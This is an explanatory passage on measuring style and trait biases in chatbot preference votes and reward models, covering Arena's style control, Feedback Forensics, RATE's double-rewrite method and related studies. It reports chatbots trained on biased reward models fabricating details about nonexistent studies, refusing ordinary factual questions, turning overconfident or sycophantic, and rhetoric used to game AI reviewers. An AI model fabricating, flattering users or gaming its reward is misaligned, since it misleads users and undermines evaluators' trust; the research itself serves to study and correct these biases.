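Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, applied style control to loading time as well as to features of the answer's text. In its chat app, users talk to a model of their choice, and the app occasionally asks them to compare that model's next answer with another model's. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the resulting leaderboard, which controls for differences in length, amount of Markdown and loading time. A separate term accounts for which model was already in the conversation.

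Scale AI measures length as the raw difference in token counts, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens are as far apart as answers of 500 and 520. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people subconsciously take a delay as a sign of deeper thought, but says a confounder missing from the regression could also explain the pattern.

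The controls changed the ranking considerably. "Thinking" here means that the same Claude model used extra computation to reason before answering.

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
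| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest answers, lost first place. OpenAI's o3 gained four places from the Markdown control alone because the version Scale AI used often returned unformatted text. The loading-time and length controls cancelled that gain.

Controlling for loading time raises the same question as controlling for length. Slow servers add loading time without improving the answer, so correcting for that is fair. But extra reasoning also takes time, and if it improves an answer, the control removes some of the credit. Scale AI found that the thinking versions did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, so the control could remove some credit they deserved.

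With all three controls, the two versions of Claude Opus 4 went from a tie for sixth place to third and eighth, so the controls affected how large the disadvantage of thinking appeared. Scale AI's broader finding that thinking has limited benefits in everyday chat does not depend on the controls, because no thinking version ranked above its counterpart even without them. The benefits were limited because difficult prompts were rare in the app.

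### Style control in late 2026

Style control has been the default on Arena's main text leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* describes the style-controlled ranking of October 28, 2026 as the default view, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. Anyone who looks up a model's rank on Arena is therefore probably seeing an estimate that controls for length and formatting.

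Outsiders can partly check the calculation. Arena has published its ranking code and an example of the style-controlled leaderboard, as described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. In July 2025 it also released 140,000 conversations with their votes and style counts. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time.

Arena doesn't apply style control by default on every leaderboard. In August 2025, about three weeks after launching a leaderboard for models that search the web, it reported that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. It made the plain Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference, and no later reversal appears in the changelog. A style coefficient estimated from one kind of conversation may not apply to another.

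Sentiment control doesn't seem to have become part of the main ranking. Chen and colleagues wrote that they would soon add it to all categories, but it doesn't appear in the changelog, and the style counts in the July 2025 data cover only tokens and Markdown. The default ranking therefore appears not to adjust for any advantage a model gains from a cheerful or caring tone.

Arena has used the same regression to correct for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into comparisons, and found two biases in the resulting votes. People favored the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier part of the conversation came from the same company's models. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. The correction for position is easier to justify than the one for length, because appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better.

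The following month, Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that relies less on votes. Its signals include whether users download the files an agent produces, whether they express disapproval and how often they have to try again. In September, Arena changed one of the signals, which had measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. That measure gave models that made more mistakes more chances to score well and gave no credit for being right the first time.

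## Which personality traits raters reward: Feedback Forensics

Arena's regressions cover a few features that a program can count and a coarse label for tone. Voters may also respond to confidence, politeness, empathy or admissions of doubt. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a free software toolkit that compares 40 such traits with existing votes.

### How the method works

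The toolkit takes pairs of answers and a record of which answer in each pair people preferred. An AI annotator, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair without seeing that record and marks which answer shows more of a trait. It can also mark that the trait doesn't apply or that both answers show it. For the two houseplant answers, it would probably mark the caring one as more empathetic and more verbose, and neither as more offensive.

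Three numbers then summarize how the marks compare with the votes. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how often the marks and votes agree, beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The toolkit shuffles the order of the answers before the annotator sees them, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is 1 if voters always chose the answer with more of the trait, 0 if they chose it half the time and −1 if they never did. Ties don't count. The third number, strength, combines the other two:

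Strength = κ × relevance

In a sample of 10,000 Arena conversations, Gemini labeled one answer's formatting as more structured in 7,082 pairs, a relevance of 0.71. Voters chose the more structured answer in about 62% of those pairs, so kappa is (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.24. Strength is relevance times kappa, or 0.71 × 0.24 = 0.17.

Multiplying kappa by relevance keeps rare traits from topping the list. Only 70 of the 10,000 pairs differed in offensiveness, but voters usually preferred the more offensive answer, which gives a kappa of 0.74. By kappa alone, offensiveness would be the most rewarded trait on Arena, although it could have affected fewer than 1% of the votes. Multiplying by relevance gives it a strength of 0.005.

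### What Arena's voters rewarded

The conversations date from June to August 2024, just before and during the launch of style control. These are the results for eleven of the traits:

| An answer that... | Relevance | Kappa | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
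| makes more confident statements | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| agrees more with the user | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| uses a more enthusiastic tone | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| is more empathetic | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| has a friendlier tone | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | 0.27 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | 0.07 | −0.75 | −0.05 |
| is more concise | 0.47 | −0.20 | −0.09 |

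Structure's top score for strength doesn't mean voters cared about it most. When Gemini saw a difference in correctness, voters chose the more correct answer about two thirds of the time, more often than they chose the more structured one. Correctness ranks third in strength because Gemini saw a difference in only 30% of pairs.

Friendliness and empathy had almost no connection with winning, which fits the small tone coefficients in Arena's regression. Confidence mattered more, with voters choosing the more confident answer about 62% of the time and the answer that admitted more uncertainty 41% of the time. A model trained on these votes would learn to sound confident, which would be harmful unless the more confident answers were also more often right.

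Findeis and colleagues also used the toolkit to compare the customized Llama 4 Maverick on Arena with the version Meta released. They replaced the votes with a rule that always picks the Arena version, so a strength near 1 means that almost all of its answers showed more of the trait than the released version's. The Arena version scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.92 for complimenting the user's question and 0.84 for empathy. If its voters had the same tastes as the 2024 voters, the extra length probably helped it more than the warmth did.

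### How reliable the labels are

Two of the paper's authors labeled ten traits in 101 Arena pairs without seeing Gemini's choices. When a trait was marked relevant in both their combined label and Gemini's, the two labels matched 88% of the time on average. The two humans agreed equally often. Asking Gemini three times and keeping only unanimous verdicts raised its agreement with the humans to 95%, but the main results use single verdicts because they cost a third as much.

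Gemini did worst on factual correctness. It matched the human label 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 90% agreement between the two humans. Gemini also tended to mark the same answers as more correct, more structured, longer and more confident. Findeis and colleagues think these traits often occur together, but that Gemini's biases may exaggerate the link. If Gemini's correctness labels depend partly on the other traits, the 0.11 for correctness partly measures style.

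To test the effect of changing the annotator, a 2026 update to the paper used both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare ten models' answers with GPT-4o's on the same 500 prompts. The two annotators agreed closely on length, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.74 and 0.75 for verbosity. But they gave the same model 0.47 and −0.22 for politeness, and GPT-5.1 Chat −0.12 and 0.44 for confident statements. Annotators may favor models from their own company, but that can't explain the disagreement over GPT-5.1 Chat, which comes from OpenAI. The finding that Arena's voters reward confidence therefore depends on how Gemini 2.5 Flash rates confidence.

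Labels for correctness might improve if annotators could look things up. In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) gave AI annotators web search and code execution to judge factual, math and coding answers. The tools often but not always improved their judgments. The thesis also has a chapter on Feedback Forensics, whose annotator works without such tools.

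### Different tasks and different raters

In the first version of their paper, Findeis and colleagues split some of the Arena votes by writing task. Several preferences reversed:

| Strength of... | Professional emails | Résumés and cover letters | Songwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| More concise | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| More formal language | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
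| More structured formatting | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

People who wanted an email preferred short, informal answers, while people who wanted a résumé preferred longer, more formal ones. The table has no confidence intervals, so the smallest values may not differ from zero. Even so, it suggests that a single length coefficient for all of Arena averages over tasks where raters prefer longer answers and tasks where they don't.

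Preferences also vary between raters who see the same answers. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,000 pairs, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For structured formatting, the figures were 0.22 to 0.23, 0.25 to 0.26 and 0.29, respectively. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules. Alternatively, at least for traits like formality, GPT-4 Turbo's interpretation of the trait may be closer to Gemini's than the human raters' interpretation is. The differences are modest. Among the five traits on which the raters differed most, the largest gap was 0.08.

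Raters rewarded a friendlier tone more in MultiPref and PRISM than on Arena. The trait had a strength of 0.02 on Arena, 0.12 in MultiPref and 0.09 in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested subjects such as abortion and religion. A developer who trains on MultiPref therefore has more reason to worry about caring phrases than one would expect from Arena's votes.

Raters can disagree because they see different traits in the answers or because they value the same traits differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes for judge models. In the study, 21 judge models compared 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail.

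Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one pair about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which answer was better. All of them found the same answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other answer more insightful. The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates agreement because it leaves out comparisons in which a judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Agreement was also weaker on substance, with judges who chose different winners agreeing about factual accuracy only 64% of the time.

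Cao and colleagues then used a logistic regression to estimate how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. Each judge's weights were stable across different halves of the data but differed considerably from other judges' weights, with an average correlation of 0.61. Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights summarize a judge's choices but don't show how it reached them.

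Researchers can also change the weights. When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to each dataset's own preference labels, the judges' average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, with no change to the models. In principle, a developer could use this method to reduce the effect of warmth on a judge's choices. But the new weights are only as good as the labels, which conflict between datasets. The preferred answers tended to be more verbose in one dataset and less verbose in another.

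### Finding traits without a list

A fixed list of traits can miss preferences that nobody thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for traits in the data instead. They converted both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learned to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four for a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature after reading examples, and a smaller model checked the descriptions on other pairs. A regression estimated how each feature related to winning, controlling for answer length.

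The network isn't given the votes, so its features describe only how the answers in a dataset differ. Movva and colleagues call these differences "measurable preferences", because votes can't show a preference between answers that don't differ. For example, if every answer opened with "I care deeply", the votes couldn't show whether people liked the phrase.

On Arena, responses with Markdown formatting had a win rate 19 percentage points higher, and responses that refused a request had one 31 points lower. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, the win rate was 14 points lower for answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. This resembles the penalty for admitting uncertainty on Arena, but the feature combines honest doubt with evasion, and raters may have been punishing only the evasion. Voters on Arena and Reddit favored flippant jokes, while raters in HH-RLHF disliked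 them.

Movva and colleagues removed math, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their results therefore describe preferences in open-ended conversation and don't show how raters weigh style against correctness.

Movva and colleagues also showed that such preferences carry over into a reward model. In many of the Arena pairs with a refusal, the other answer complied with a harmful request and won. They reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. On a safety test where guessing would give 25%, its accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% without the reversals. Its other scores barely changed.

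### When a trait only accompanies a better answer

Findeis and colleagues use "encouraged" to mean only that a trait correlates with winning. The strength metric is even more prone to confounding than Arena's style coefficients, because it measures one trait at a time and doesn't control for length or for which model wrote the answer.

Suppose again that more capable models give better plant advice and also use more caring language. In 71% of pairs, one answer uses more caring language than the other, and raters prefer that answer in 62% of those pairs, solely for its advice. Caring language would then have a strength of 0.17, the same as structured formatting on Arena, even though it didn't affect any votes.

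Movva and colleagues found a real case that may work like this. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, even though three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject everywhere, because it can pick up a feature that didn't cause the votes.

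Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* tries to separate good answers from pleasing ones. Prolific sells human feedback data to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that ordinary people are good judges. By June 2026, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States had talked to pairs of unnamed models and cast 50,769 votes with a clear winner. A judge model scored the conversations for qualities such as achieving the user's goal, sycophancy and length.

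Raters chose a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering 2.49 times as often as they chose a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. Most votes seem to fall into neither group, because Prolific puts the share decided by surface qualities at only 6.6% to 9%. The judge model may also give polished answers higher scores for effectiveness, as Gemini's correctness labels seem to favor polish. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't check.

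An answer one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival still had 1.33 times the odds of winning, or a 57% chance if the two were otherwise evenly matched. Controlling for each model's overall strength reduced the ratio to 1.12, or a 53% chance. A reward model isn't given the name of the model that wrote an answer, so one trained on the pooled votes would learn the larger association. A chatbot trained with that reward model could then become sycophantic even if the voters mostly rewarded substance.

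The pooled ratio is higher than 1.12, which suggests that the stronger models in the data were, on average, more sycophantic. Prolific instead attributes the difference between the two ratios to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That explanation seems backwards, because weak models lose more often, so their sycophancy would push the pooled ratio below 1.12.

In the study, answers that expressed an appropriate degree of certainty won slightly less often than their rivals, which matches the Feedback Forensics result on confidence. Longer answers had 0.96 times the odds of winning, whereas Arena's 2025 length coefficient corresponds to 1.27 times the odds. Prolific recruited a broad sample of the public, while Arena's voters choose to visit the site, which may explain part of the difference in the length results.

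Prolific's results also show that explanations made after the fact can mislead. Prolific showed a language model which answers had won, asked it to explain why, and turned the explanations into new features. These features made predictions 1.4 points worse when a model scored them without seeing the votes. Movva and colleagues' features are less prone to this problem because the network found them without access to the votes.

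Controlling for a model's strength doesn't remove every confounder. The same model may flatter users more in conversations that are going well, and raters would then vote for it because of its help rather than its flattery. Experiments that add flattery to an otherwise unchanged answer avoid this problem.

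## Rewriting an answer twice to find what a reward model rewards

Adding flattery to an answer without changing anything else is hard, because the language model doing the rewriting tends to tidy up the rest of the text too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed a simple correction in which the model rewrites every answer twice. The paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, uses this method to measure which attributes of an answer raise a reward model's score.

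### The effect of an attribute

RATE deals with attributes that an answer either has or lacks, such as a caring tone. For length, researchers have to pick a cutoff between short and long. For every answer, imagine two versions that are identical except for the attribute. Y(1) has it and Y(0) lacks it. If R is the reward model's score and X the prompt, the average treatment effect (ATE) of the attribute is

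ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

where E stands for the average over all prompts and answers. The term "treatment" comes from medicine, where researchers want to know how much better patients do with a drug than the same patients would have done without it.

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only answers that originally had the attribute. For a caring tone, it is how many points caring answers would lose, on average, without that tone. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers the remaining answers and is how many points they would gain, on average, from a caring tone. If chatbots mostly use a caring tone with worried users, and the reward model adds points for it only in those conversations, the ATT will be larger than the ATU.

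Each real answer exists in only one version, so the method that Reber and colleagues call naive compares different answers, subtracting the average score of all plain ones from the average score of all caring ones. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points for good plant advice, 1 point for poor advice and nothing for tone. If 80% of the caring answers and 20% of the plain ones contain good advice, the caring answers average 2.6 points and the plain ones 1.4. The naive method then gives an estimate of 1.2 points for the effect of tone, but the difference comes entirely from a confounder, the quality of the advice.

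### Why one rewrite misleads

Rewriting each answer avoids this problem because the caring and plain versions then start from the same advice. Reber and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the rewriting and told it to adjust the attribute but "change *nothing* else". But it also corrected spelling, dropped stray HTML tags and made casual text slightly more formal.

In one of the paper's examples, a reward model scored a text with typos at −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the text to change the attribute under study but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that the attribute changes the score by 2.0 points. When GPT-4o changed the attribute back, the typos did not return and the score stayed at −5.6. The two rewrites differ in the attribute but have the same clean spelling and the same score, so the 2.0 points came from fixing the typos.

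If the reward model favors clean spelling, the correction raises the score of whichever version GPT-4o wrote. The estimated effect of an attribute will therefore be too high when GPT-4o adds the attribute and too low when GPT-4o removes it.

### The algorithm

RATE has four steps:

1. Label each answer as having or lacking the attribute, by hand or with a classifier.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer so that the attribute flips.
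3. Have it rewrite the result so that the attribute flips back.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.

If Re(y, w) is a rewrite of answer y that gives the attribute the value w, the estimates are:

ATT = average of [R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))] over answers with the attribute

ATU = average of [R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))] over answers without it

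The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the share of answers in each group. None of the three estimates uses the original answer's score. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

They also published randomly chosen examples with their scores. Eight of them come from ELI5, a collection of explanations that people wrote on Reddit. The attribute is length, and the scores come from ArmoRM, an open reward model whose scores in the published examples mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.18. Averaging these examples gives the following estimates for the effect of a longer answer:

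| Original answers | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.0291 | 0.0041 |
| Four long answers | 0.0085 | 0.0000 |
| All eight | 0.0188 | 0.0020 |

Eight answers are too few to judge ArmoRM, but they show how large the correction can be. Most of the correction comes from the short answers, which were casual forum posts. After two rewrites they were short again but scored 0.025 higher than the originals, so GPT-4o's polish had raised the score more than length did. Reber and colleagues found that the two methods also gave very different estimates on the full ELI5 data.

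### The proof

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimates are correct on average if two assumptions hold. They divide the features of an answer into the attribute W, features Z that rewriting leaves alone (such as the topic), and features ξ that rewriting may change (such as spelling).

They assume that the rewriter's errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether GPT-4o adds warmth or removes it, the spelling, formality and other changeable features of the result come from the same distribution, P_Re:

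Re(Y(W, Z, ξ), w) has the same distribution as Y(w, Z, ξ̃), with ξ̃ drawn from P_Re

They also assume that these features add to the reward without interacting with the attribute:

R(X, Y(W, Z, ξ)) = R_WZ(X, W, Z) + R_ξ(X, ξ)

Take a caring answer to prompt x with fixed features z. The expected score of the first rewrite, which is plain, is R_WZ(x, 0, z) plus the average of R_ξ over the rewriter's errors. The expected score of the second rewrite, which is caring again, is R_WZ(x, 1, z) plus the same average. Subtracting one from the other leaves

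R_WZ(x, 1, z) − R_WZ(x, 0, z)

A perfect pair of answers would have identical spelling and formality, so R_ξ would also cancel and leave the same difference. The argument for plain answers is the same with the order reversed. The estimate for a single answer can be far off because the two rewrites contain different random errors. But the average over many answers is unbiased, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers.

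### When removing warmth also removes advice

In this invented example, the rewriter's errors depend on whether it is removing or adding the caring opening. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each of the three sentences of houseplant advice and half a point for the opening. When the rewriter removes the opening, it also drops the sentence about waiting a few days. When it adds an opening, it doesn't change the advice, so the dropped sentence stays missing.

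| Original answer | Score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The true effect is 0.5. For the caring answer, both rewrites lack the advice sentence, so the loss cancels and RATE gives the correct effect. For the plain answer, only the second rewrite lacks it, so RATE counts the lost advice as an effect of warmth. Adding the second rewrite therefore corrects the estimate for the caring answer but introduces an error into the estimate for the plain one. If half the answers are caring, both methods estimate the ATE at 1.0, twice its true value. A large gap between the ATT and the ATU could be a sign of this error, although the two effects can also really differ.

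In a similar published example, an answer described what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. GPT-4o changed this to "unable to" when told to make the answer negative, then restored the claim when it made the text positive again. ArmoRM scored the three versions 0.107, 0.039 and 0.109. Comparing the negative version with either the original or the second rewrite puts the effect of positive wording at about 0.07, but much of that may be a penalty for getting the facts wrong. The second rewrite couldn't separate the two effects because the claim changed each time the sentiment did.

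The second rewrite may also fail to restore the attribute itself. In one example, a helpful answer listed five hit songs of the 2000s, and GPT-4o's less helpful version was "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Asked to make that helpful, GPT-4o added "Of course!" and said that the user might enjoy exploring the songs, but it didn't name any. This restored the trait language of a helpful answer without the substance. The reward model's score fell from 0.102 to 0.059 after the first rewrite and rose only to 0.068 after the second. RATE, which compares the two rewrites, therefore measures an effect of 0.009, while comparing the original answer with the first rewrite gives 0.043. GPT-4o had little chance of doing better, because the researchers showed it neither the user's question nor the original list.

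### When warmth works only in casual text

An attribute can also interact with the features that rewriting changes. Suppose a reward model gives a casual answer 2.0 points, or 2.5 with a caring opening, and gives a polished answer 3.0 points with or without the opening. If all the original answers are casual, the true effect of the opening is 0.5. But the rewriter polishes every answer, so RATE compares two polished answers and finds no effect. The rewriter makes the same errors in both directions, so the only assumption that fails is that the effects of the opening and the rewriter's errors add without interacting.

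RATE thus measures an attribute's effect in text that sounds like GPT-4o. The effect may differ in other text, depending on the reward model. *One Bias After Another* reports that five reward models scored text typical of particular language models systematically higher or lower. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual writing styles. A preference for a style doesn't affect RATE's estimate if it raises both rewrites' scores equally, but these correlations don't show whether it does.

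### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues tested the correction by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. There is no obvious reason for a review's first letter to affect its reward, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be close to zero. One review began "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date". ArmoRM scored it 0.064, then 0.096 after the first rewrite and 0.095 after the second. Across the four published reviews with added typos, comparing the original with one rewrite gives an average effect of −0.018, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.0001.

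In two of these four reviews, however, GPT-4o's first rewrite still began with a vowel. If an attribute does matter, failed rewrites like these push the estimated effect toward zero. The vowel test can't detect this problem because the true effect there is already zero.

A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a review is positive. The classifier was accurate, so Reber and colleagues assumed that length would have almost no effect on its output. They drew samples of about 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all positive reviews were long and all negative ones were short. As the correlation grew, the naive method's estimate of the effect of length became large, while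 RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

In a third test, they used ArmoRM and 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and complexity. They made helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect rose with this correlation, while RATE's barely changed. The single-rewrite estimate was also nearly constant, though slightly less stable. One rewrite is evidently enough to handle correlations in the dataset, and the second is needed only to cancel changes the rewriter introduces. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, so this test shows that RATE's estimate is stable but not that it is correct.

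### Less length bias than it seemed

Reber and colleagues then examined three open reward models that were near the top of a public benchmark in 2024. The naive method indicated a considerable bias toward long answers in one of them, FsfairX. Using RATE, they found a much smaller bias, and they conclude that correlations in the evaluation data may have led people to overstate it.

NCSOFT built the second model, OffsetBias, to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including length bias. According to RATE, OffsetBias corrected the length bias but also lowered the scores of complex answers. ArmoRM, the third model, showed neither problem.

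These results depend on how GPT-4o rewrites an answer when told to make it "longer" or "more complex". For example, it lengthened a short ELI5 answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching by repeating the explanation in more words, with hardly any new information. The score rose from 0.113 to 0.127 for the longer version, then to 0.138 when GPT-4o shortened it again. Comparing the original with the longer version suggests that length helped, but the two rewrites, compared with each other, suggest the opposite. RATE measures the effect of padding here, and Hu and colleagues' experiments with repeated text suggest that padding should bring little benefit.

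When GPT-4o rewrote answers to make them more complex, it often made them pompous. For example, it changed a football team's having "made a gift" to a children's charity to having "bestowed a philanthropic gift" on it. The penalty for complexity that Reber and colleagues found in the reward model OffsetBias may not be a flaw, because the model may just be penalizing pompous writing.

Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, a language model padded correct answers to grade-school math problems from about 170 words to 480. When the correct answer was padded, the oldest of the five reward models chose it over a wrong one more often, but several newer models chose it less often, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length. The language model rewrote each answer only once, so changes other than length may have contributed.

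### Other ways to deal with unwanted changes

Single edits also mislead in experiments on prompts. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Rewording one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure alone isn't evidence of gender bias. When they repeated an earlier study of medical prompts and compared each edit with a harmless paraphrase of similar size, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect. The paraphrases measure how much a model reacts to any change at all, which RATE doesn't measure separately.

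*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) has a model rewrite each scientific paper in two opposite directions and compares the two versions. Both come directly from the original, so neither is rewritten twice. This wouldn't fix the houseplant example, because the colder version would still lose a sentence that the warmer one kept. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead trains a representation of reward-model biases with an extra dimension for changes that different kinds of rewrite share.

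Researchers don't need a rewriter to test fixed phrases. *One Bias After Another* added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of correct answers without changing the answers themselves. The reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average. A program could also delete "let me be careful" without changing the rest of an answer. But a warm tone usually runs through a whole answer, so deleting a list of phrases would leave most of it in place.

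Rewrites can also help correct biased judges. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) shows that agreement among judge models isn't enough to tell whether they share good judgment or a bias. Its method changes the formatting, length or presentation of answers, using either fixed rules or a language model, and gives less weight to judgments that shift with these changes. On a set of Arena votes, a panel of small judge models using this method matched the voters 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier method they tested. The method treats any shift in score as bias, so if a rewrite accidentally drops useful advice, it will learn to give less weight to the judges that correctly lowered their scores.

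### No ground truth for rewrites

Reber and colleagues had no reference versions to compare their rewrites with, because nobody can observe the perfect counterfactual. They read samples, adjusted the instructions and tried again, which caught some obvious problems. When an answer was phrased as a question, GPT-4o tended to answer it instead of rewriting it. It was also hard to get models with safety training to make text less helpful. Some answers had no sentiment to reverse, and GPT-4o turned a question about folding clothes "always the same size" into one about folding them "annoyingly the same size". The researchers dropped datasets where the attribute often made no sense.

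Reading samples doesn't scale to thousands of rewrites, so later researchers have used judge models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two of them grade rewrites of 50 pairs of answers from 1 to 10 on how well they changed the intended feature and preserved the rest. But judge models can overlook important changes in meaning. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) altered the meaning of short passages, for example by turning "often" into "always". Four judge models wrongly approved such changes 23 to 60 percentage points more often when they were part of a broader rewrite than when they were the only edit. One judge described the change from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the rewrite. With a checklist, three of the four approved at most one altered passage each, while the fourth still approved 19 of 80. Asking about specific facts therefore seems safer than asking for a general grade,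 and later studies that rewrite the style of a text check whether its facts are preserved.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

RATE measures a reward model, and Reber and colleagues caution that its results don't directly predict how a chatbot trained with that model will behave. The chatbot may never learn a behavior that the reward model scores highly, or it may learn one that nobody measured.

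In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small chatbots with two reward models of similar accuracy, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama, and used two stronger reward models as a standard of true quality. Some of the reward the chatbots gained in training was not matched by a gain in true quality. To find out what had earned this excess, they wrote eight programs that each removed one behavior, such as formatting or disclaimers, and kept the remaining text word for word. The eight behaviors together accounted for only 6% to 30% of the excess.

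Some of the reward models' preferences did predict behavior. Before training, the Qwen reward model scored invented details above honest uncertainty, and chatbots trained with it made up details about nonexistent studies, laws or companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The Llama reward model came to give higher scores to answers that told users how to look something up, and its chatbots left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Both reward models gave similar scores to answers that went along with a user's wrong suggestion and answers that didn't, and this form of sycophancy hardly changed in training.

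Correcting one bias in a reward model can create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on trivia questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers is enough to determine whether a correction has removed a bias or only shifted it to another feature. This limitation applies to a near-zero RATE estimate on ELI5. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out a shift. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot or select answers, then checking the resulting answers for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Researchers could also run RATE on those answers,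 since it works on any answers they can label and rewrite.

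## Adding flattery, jargon and padding, then scoring again

RATE can show that a reward model gives extra points for a feature, but not whether people would agree. Some readers prefer a list to a paragraph, for example. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same pairs of rewritten answers to people and models and counted how often their choices differed. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

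### Five features

The study covers length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer and then rewrote it twice, as in RATE, first adding more of one feature and then removing it.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the health benefits of regular exercise. The plain answer says that research has shown several benefits. The sycophantic version tells the user that they are absolutely right to ask, and that exercise is as good for them as their insightful question suggests.

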